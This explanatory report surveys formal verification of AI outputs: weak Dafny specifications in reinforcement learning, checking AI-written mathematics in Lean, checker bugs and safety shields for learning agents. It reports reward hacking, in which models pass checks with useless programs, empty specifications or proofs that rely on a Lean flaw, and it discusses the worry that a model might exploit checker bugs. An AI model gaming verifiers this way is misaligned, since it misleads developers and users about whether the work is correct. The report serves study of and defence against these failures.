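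The verification rate and the patch success rate measure different things, because the verifier checks only the Nagini program, a separate and much smaller piece of code than the patch. In the final round of testing, 95 of the 109 Nagini programs verified and 79 patches passed. In at least 16 cases, then, the model wrote a program that verified but submitted a patch that failed. The 79 successful patches may still contain errors that the tests missed.

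The share of issues resolved rose along with the proof rate when the specialist was used, but showed no clear trend without it. The patch also had its own reward based on the hidden tests, so the experiment can't show whether learning to prove the behaviour helped the model fix the code.

### When the specification is too weak

The audit keeps a specification from changing, but it doesn't protect against one that was wrong from the start. For example, if the array search lacked its third postcondition, the one about earlier positions, a program that always returns the array's length, meaning "not found", would satisfy the other two. Dafny would correctly accept this program even though it never finds anything.

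Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes a model that learned to take advantage of this. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model on programming exercises translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification or used certain banned constructs. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Because of the partial credit, the final figure means that between 53% and 58% of programs verified.

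Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. One exercise, about packing cowbells, had a specification that required only a result of zero or more, and the model's program returned zero. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The checks for altered specifications were on, but they had nothing to detect because the model had not changed the specifications.

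Tan counts both programs as *specification hacking*, but only the cowbell program harms a user, because it is useless and still passes the filter. The farm program returns the right area, so a filter could safely release it, though it is poor evidence that the model can program. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts.

For the next run, Tan used another language model to grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how well the specification matched the exercise, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these grades left 1,149 tasks, including 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first run. On the filtered tasks, the average reward started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end. These results can't be treated as a corrected version of the 58.1%, because the filter also removed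 easy tasks and the new set drew on other sources.

Learning is also slower on the cleaner tasks, because there are more groups in which every attempt fails, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Weak specifications had made the first set of tasks easy to both learn from and exploit.

Tan had more success with a larger, 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts and received the verifier's errors after each failure. The share of filtered tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, but it rarely used the errors to repair a program. Among the held-out attempts that Tan logged, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try. The model that Ma and colleagues trained was much better at repair, recovering from 89% of failed first submissions late in its SWE-Proof code run.

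A weak specification lets the same bad programs pass whether the checker's verdict is used as a filter or as a reward. The damage can be much greater with a reward, because training reinforces whatever passes. Suppose that on the cowbell task, 1% of a model's attempts just return zero and always pass. The other 99% try to solve the problem and pass one time in ten. A filter accepts about 11% of all attempts, and 9% of the programs it releases are useless. Training can raise the reward most quickly by making the useless attempts more common. If they grow to 90% of the total, the acceptance rate rises to 91%, which looks to the developer like an enormous improvement, but 99% of the released programs are useless.

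Even carefully built benchmarks have specifications that an incorrect program can meet. One SWE-Proof task concerns the list of operations needed to rename a database table. The specification requires the list to be empty if the name hasn't changed and to contain at least one operation if it has. According to a comment in the file, it deliberately leaves the exact operations open. A program that renamed the table but didn't update the tables linked to it would still verify. The 100% on SWE-Proof means that every program met its specification, and Ma and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a specification requires the right thing.

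### Rewarding stronger specifications

The danger is greatest when the model writes the specification itself. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. When the verifier's verdict is the only reward, the easiest way to earn it is to write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

Their first safeguard is a list of answers that earn nothing, including empty specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, any use of `assume`, and any change to the program. Without this rule, an empty specification would earn 0.5 points for being readable, compiling and verifying. A serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.2, so the model would learn to write empty specifications.

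A list can't cover every weak specification, so the second safeguard measures how strong each specification is. The researchers run each program on sample inputs, record the outputs and change them to wrong ones. A good specification should reject the wrong outputs. For a program that finds the largest number in an array, the correct output for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5, and the wrong ones include 3 and 100. A specification that requires only that the output be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 100. Also requiring the output to be an element of the array rules out 100. Once a specification verifies, up to half of the total reward depends on the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

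One example shows how easily people miss gaps in a specification. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The dataset's own specification requires only that a match exist if the method reports one, so a method that always reports "not found" satisfies it. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The trained model's specification requires the method to report "found" exactly when a match exists, and it rejected all eight.

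The gains were modest on a harder benchmark. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of programs that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues separately tested a smaller model without the reward for verification. Its specifications then rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer of the specifications verified than before any reinforcement learning. That makes sense, because a specification that forbids every output rejects all the wrong ones, but no program can satisfy it.

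The wrong outputs are a finite set of tests, so a specification can reject them all and still accept other wrong outputs. An output also counts as wrong when it differs from the existing program's output. If that program has a bug, the right answer counts as wrong, and a specification that requires the bug gets the highest reward.

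## Mathematical proofs checked in Lean

When a model writes a mathematical proof, the specification is the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians turned to formal checkers partly because some proofs are too long for referees to check with certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then started a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to have a computer check every step.

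In Lean, a large program translates what a person or a model has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks each step of the translated proof against fixed rules. If a bug in the first program produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it, so most of Lean can stay outside the trusted base. The trusted base includes the kernel, the theorem's statement and every definition the statement uses. Many of those definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that human experts review.

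### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, so the release included both checked and unchecked outputs from the same model.

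Published figures for the share checked in Lean differ because they measure different things. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The first figure should be higher, because a paper's Lean code may prove only part of it. For example, one manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

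In his post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. That leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. These counts don't fully agree, since 45% of 722 would be 325 papers, not 290. It seems safe to say that between a third and a little over two-fifths of the manuscripts had a Lean proof of their main result.

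OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Buzzard's post. This is very weak evidence that the Lean proofs work, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error that occurred at random would have been in that group about 55% of the time. The reason to trust a checked theorem is the check, and it would be just as good a reason if OpenAI had withdrawn nothing.

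### Judging the unchecked manuscripts

The checked papers give a lower bound on the model's overall accuracy, as verifiability did for the GCD model. If 35% of the manuscripts have a valid Lean proof of their main theorem, at least 35% of the main theorems are true. The bound doesn't show whether any of the other 65% are true. It is also provisional, because Buzzard notes that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs, though he had no reason to expect failures.

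The checked papers give one reason to be more cautious about the others. A false theorem can't have a valid Lean proof, so any false theorems must be in the unchecked papers. Suppose 5% of the 722 main theorems are false, or about 36, and 300 papers have a valid Lean proof. All 36 false theorems are then among the remaining 422 papers, where the error rate is about 8.5%.

How much a missing Lean proof should make us doubt a paper depends on why the proof is missing. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI went ahead with the release before some formalisations were finished. A missing proof is no reason to doubt a paper that was still waiting to be formalised. If several attempts at formalisation failed, the paper may well contain a gap, though it may also just use mathematics that Mathlib lacks.

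Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is a judgement about the model's average quality, and the checked papers give it some support, since a model that can prove hundreds of hard theorems is probably not producing nonsense in the unchecked papers. Experts could estimate the error rate by fully checking 50 of the unchecked papers, chosen at random. If all 50 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among the unchecked papers would be about 6%, which would still allow for about two dozen false papers without identifying any of them.

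Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been filtering, and it would have held back the three bad papers, but also more than half of the collection, most of which is probably correct.

Even when a paper comes with a complete Lean proof, its written argument is unchecked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a written proof with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader of the written proof is therefore relying on an argument that Lean's kernel hasn't checked.

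### The four criteria and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, which Alpöge says would be far too long for any human to check. There was no conventional paper to referee. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which applies four criteria from Buzzard's post: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

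The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. In Mathlib, it is the statement that for every complex number s, if s is a zero of the zeta function, is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The first exclusion removes the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis was never meant to cover. Without it, the statement would be false. The second exclusion removes 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so this exclusion ensures that the arbitrary value at 1 doesn't affect the statement.

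Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formalisation more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to fit what they could prove.

*Compilation.* Lean code that doesn't compile proves nothing, and checking whether a library this big compiles takes a lot of work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same result. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of its modules (files) compiled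 without an error.

A Lean theorem named "RiemannHypothesis" may not state the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough to redefine the natural numbers or basic operations, so a statement can look like a famous theorem but mean something else. The reviewers therefore wrote the intended statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the one proved in Alpöge's library, and the two were identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition in those files.

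Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could interfere with the kernel. To avoid this, the reviewers exported the proof to a data file, about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, that contains no executable code. They also listed the axioms that the theorems depend on and found only the three standard ones. Lean allows an author to assume a convenient fact as an axiom, or to let compiled code settle a calculation, which would require trusting the whole compiler as well. Either would have appeared in the list.

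Several checkers then went through the proof:

| Checker | How it relates to the official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | – | Accepted all 175,187 modules, one at a time |
| lean4lean | Derived from it | Accepted all modules, five of them only after a higher step limit |
| nanoda | Written independently, in Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Written independently, with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the full export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

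The official kernel uses only one thread, so it is much slower on the full export. Sutherland's run was still unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. But by then the Lean and Mathlib communities had listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export.

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Five modules also hit lean4lean's step limit at first. Both are examples of incompleteness in practice, since checking a valid proof required a newer program or a higher limit. Nobody took either failure as a sign that the proof was wrong.

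### Why nobody has to trust Claude

Claude supplied much of the argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Alpöge acknowledges the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand. A sound checker's guarantee doesn't depend on the generator, so it holds whether or not Alpöge or Claude understood the steps. With an ordinary proof, Alpöge's lack of understanding would be alarming, because a referee who can't follow an argument can't vouch for it.

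Sutherland published the export with its digital fingerprints and the commands for repeating the checks. Other people had already got the same export on their own machines, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it. This matters because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If his log were the only evidence, we would still have to trust Claude to report the results honestly. Instead, we have to trust the checkers, the compilers that built them and the definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

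The checkers' acceptance also covers only the theorems in the file. These were the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about wider families, and the acceptance does not cover those claims.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

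Four months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no openly missing steps, and both the Lean kernel and nanoda accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts the episode and adds that other proof assistants have also had bugs that let them accept wrong proofs.

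The disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a bug in the kernel. When processing certain recursive definitions, the kernel skipped part of its type checking, which ensures that each expression is of the kind its context requires. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of the bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a plain falsehood and reported it on 28 July, and the developers published a fix an hour later. Proofs that don't use the flaw remain valid, and anyone unsure about an old proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel.

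Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a different bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, that bug could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so exporting the proof and checking it separately was a complete defence. The Collatz bug still worked after the proof was exported, and the only protection against a bug of that kind is another checker that doesn't make the same mistake.

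nanoda didn't make the same mistake. It had a bug of its own, which somebody had already reported and its developers had recently fixed, and Kumar's file exploited both. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. The release notes therefore advised users who might face malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that one accidental error in a thousand slips past checker A, and one in a thousand slips past checker B. If their failures are independent, only one error in a million slips past both, but if B is a copy of A, one in a thousand still does. The number of checkers can therefore be misleading, because a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page, lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. An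 acceptance from nanoda, which the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page describes as an independent implementation, adds more assurance than one from lean4lean.

The one-in-a-million figure applies only to accidents. Kumar's file shows that somebody who knows a bug in each checker can exploit both in one proof, even if the bugs are unrelated. To be safe against deliberate attempts, we need every false proof to fail at least one checker, and no estimate of average error rates can establish that.

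*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner, a Lean developer, explains that running several checkers had worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people began to worry that a model asked for a hard proof might look for a bug in the checkers instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that con-leche's soundness proof assumes set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might have a flaw that every faithful checker would share.

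Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But a model's proof can pass because of a bug even without such an attempt. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a flaw in older versions of Lean that let one proof command report success although no finished theorem had passed the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this flaw. The kernel was not at fault, because the proofs never properly reached it. The trusted base therefore also includes the program that collects the kernel's verdicts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checking in both training and evaluation.

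### Accepted proofs of the wrong statement

Even with a perfect kernel, a model can prove something other than what people wanted. Buzzard's post gives a plausible but false formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no sound checker will accept a proof of this version. A statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous because the checker accepts its proof, as with the weak Dafny specifications.

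Both kinds of mistake are common in the benchmarks that developers use to test theorem-proving models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks, in 13 published versions with about 10,300 problems in total. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the tools also produced a formal certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These numbers aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and many warnings are harmless. Half of the 398 come from one benchmark, ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms. A model can "prove" any statement declared as an axiom by citing it.

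Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. The usual rule that (a − b) + b equals a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. The subtraction convention can also make a claim trivial. If a problem asks for a proof that one quantity minus another is never negative, a formal version that uses natural numbers is true whatever the quantities are.

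Other errors arise when problems are translated into Lean. The formal version of a problem from a linear algebra textbook omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs. Another formal version included the inequality from the original problem but left out the second part, which was to find when the two sides are equal. In an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, one problem's assumptions contradicted each other, so a model could prove the result without doing any combinatorics, much as `assume false` got programs past Dafny.

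These errors can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems whose formal statements were provably defective and unprovable as written. Neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, many errors had made the statements too easy, and the models they tested scored lower on a corrected version. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects may partly cancel out, so a plausible total score doesn't show that the statements are right.

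Outside benchmarks, a formal statement that is easier than the intended problem can lead to false reports that the problem has been solved. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124, one of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but this version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

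In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another million-dollar problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which doesn't count under the official description of the problem unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the code again can't settle this, because the two sides could agree that the proof is valid and still disagree about what it proves.

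How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state, using definitions that experts had already vetted. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, takes far more. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it, and Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument against many mistakes, but it wouldn't catch a definition so loose that too many groups fit it.

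AI models can help look for such mismatches. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit in which the model compares each formal statement with the published theorem and tries special cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this kind of audit on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a mathematician would have to read about four warnings for each real error.

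## A reinforcement-learning agent with a safety shield

When Lean rejects a proof, the system can ask the model for another or leave the theorem unproved. But if a checker rejects "keep going" when a speeding car is one metre from a cliff, every other action, including doing nothing, also ends in a fall. The checker has to step in earlier, while the brakes can still stop the car.

A *shield* is a checker that inspects the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent, which repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shield can't halt the environment, so it must immediately pass the action or replace it with a safe one. Some machines have an obvious replacement. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless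 Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that hover and stop transmitting when the shield predicts a violation, though they can hover only while the battery lasts.

### A safety rule for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. It tries to save energy, but it doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The safety rule has four parts:

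- The level is always above 0.
- The level is always below 100.
- Whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for at least three seconds.
- Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues write this in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "next" (X) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. The third part becomes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

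In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. All four parts are *safety* properties, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the agent does later can repair it.

The model of the tank gives only limits. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model does not include probabilities or energy.

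### Working backwards from an overflow

The shield comes from solving a game. The environment chooses the flows, the controller chooses the valve setting, and the controller wins if the rule holds forever. The algorithm finds every state from which the environment could force a violation. In whole litres, the upper limit works like this:

1. A level of 100 breaks the rule.
2. At 98 litres, with the valve committed to one more second open, 2 litres may enter and bring the level to 100. This state is already lost.
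3. At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the level may reach 98 with one second to go. This state is lost too.
4. At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it may lead to 96 with two seconds to go. The tank is still safe if the valve stays closed, so the shield keeps the state and blocks the action.

The shield therefore never lets the valve open above 93 litres. From 93, the worst case is 99 litres after three seconds, when the valve can close again. The shield also stops the valve from closing below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres may drain away before it can reopen.

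The states that survive form the *winning region*. From each of them, at least one action keeps the tank inside the region whatever the flows are, so the shield always has a safe action. A checker that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 96 litres. A second later, with the level at 98, the only options might be to let the tank overflow or to break the valve rule.

The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are sound, given the model, and that they interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

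### Before or after the agent

A *preemptive* shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's list of options before the agent chooses. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "keep it closed". A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed.

A post-posed shield works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

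Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid had bombs on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively, and only unshielded robots received negative rewards. In a driving simulation, the shield also took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every rule violation without changing how well the agent learned to score.

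In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Shielding can speed up learning because it keeps the agent from spending time on disasters. In the grid worlds, the robot also learned about several actions from each override.

### If the model of the environment is wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game, the controller wins if the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield need not handle such behaviour. If the real tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The model is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the rule and the shield's code. The guarantee also requires the system to start inside the winning region.

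Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, worked out how accurate the model must be when a robot sees only part of its surroundings. For a rule that only forbids things, the model must include every change of state that can happen. Adding impossible changes makes the shield more cautious but not less safe. If the rule also requires the robot to be able to reach a goal, the set of possible changes must be exactly right, since the shield might otherwise rely on a route that doesn't exist. The model doesn't need the right probabilities in either case.

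A rule that only forbids unsafe actions does not require a robot to make progress. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shielded robot may get stuck and never finish its task, even though every action it takes is safe.

### Removing the shield after training

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. One set of agents earned rewards that encouraged risky attacks. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

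| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agents that had trained with one did worse than the agent that had never had one. With a shield, all four did about equally well, and the small differences may be due to chance.

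An agent learns to avoid a fatal move by making it and receiving a large negative reward. A shield that blocks the move also keeps the agent from learning this, so the move may look as good to the agent as a safe one. With a post-posed shield, the agent can even learn to favour an unsafe move. Suppose the tank's agent asks to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the training program credits the resulting reward to "open". The agent then learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is good, which is harmless only while the shield is in place.

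One remedy is to penalise blocked actions. In Snake, the agent lost 100 points for each one, as much as for losing a game. This helped, but the agent still did worse than the one trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early to be informative, because the shield may block a turn several moves before the collision it could lead to. Alshiekh and colleagues had also considered penalties, but concluded that the shield must stay on because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

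Another reply is to withdraw the shield gradually during training. Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps with uncertain movements. After training, agents that never had a shield committed violations in 1,023 of 5,000 episodes, averaged across the tasks. The average was 502 when the shield was switched off suddenly during training, 5 when it was faded out, and zero when it was left on. Fading it out also kept violations during training down to 27, compared with 3,153 for unshielded agents.

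These results look more favourable to temporary shields than the Snake results do, but the experiments differed. Carr and colleagues' agents went on learning after losing the shield, so they could discover what it had been blocking. Their tasks also gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often learned little. In Snake, the unshielded agent learned well, and the shielded agents lost their shields only for the test.

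Training without a shield doesn't reliably remove violations either. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment, while shielded agents never crashed. But a shield can disrupt training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) found that frequent overrides by a safe controller made one agent's learning unstable, probably because the data kept switching between the agent's behaviour and the controller's.

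### Training a language model on driving rules

A developer can also train on a temporal-logic rule without using it as a shield. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked Llama2-7B, a small open language model, for step-by-step driving plans. Their system converted each plan into a simple controller and combined it with a model of the road. A *model checker*, a program that examines every sequence of events the combined model allows, then tested it against 15 traffic rules. One rule forbids turning right while a car is approaching from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

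Given two plans for the same task, Yang and colleagues preferred the one that satisfied more rules. They fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 such pairs, using a method that makes the preferred plan more likely relative to the other. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%.

The checker caught a flaw in one of the original plans, which was for turning right at a traffic light. The plan had the car wait for green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians and then turn. While the car waited for a pedestrian, the light could turn red and another car could arrive from the left, but the car would not look left again. After fine-tuning, the model's plan had the car check for cars and pedestrians together just before turning, and it satisfied all 15 rules.

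An average above 90% could mean that nine in ten plans satisfy every rule, or that every plan breaks one of the 15 rules, since 14 out of 15 is 93%. Because the checker evaluates the whole plan before the car moves, a developer could also use it as a filter and release only plans that satisfy all 15 rules. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly and every action succeeding.

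*CarryOn* (2026) allows a direct comparison between safety training and a runtime shield for a robot policy. After fine-tuning on 19,664 safe demonstrations, the policy still committed violations in 52.6% of episodes. Adding a shield to the original policy instead reduced the rate from 71.1% to 22.7%. The shield checks the geometry of the scene as the robot perceives it, and the remaining violations show that it isn't sound. The share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%.

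### Shields when outcomes are uncertain

In many environments, no action is perfectly safe. A *probabilistic shield* estimates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues' shield for Snake calculates the chance of a collision within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent chooses as safely as possible after the action. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the safest one, so the agent always has a move. The shield makes these calculations during the game, while the snake travels to the next junction. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, whereas computing a shield in advance for a similar problem had taken about six hours with a horizon of only 10 steps.

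This is a weaker guarantee than the water tank's. The agent can reach a position where even the safest move is dangerous, because the shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead. Small risks also add up over many decisions, as they do when a filter with an imperfect checker keeps drawing new outputs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a slippery grid world with lava. Shielded agents had a few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having them throughout training, though it earned a reasonable reward.

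Recent shields also depend less on a fixed model or a fixed rule. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield learns its model of the environment while the agent trains. In most environments, this shield allowed about as many violations as one that had the true model from the start. But the first update comes after 1,000 episodes, and the shield has little information until then.

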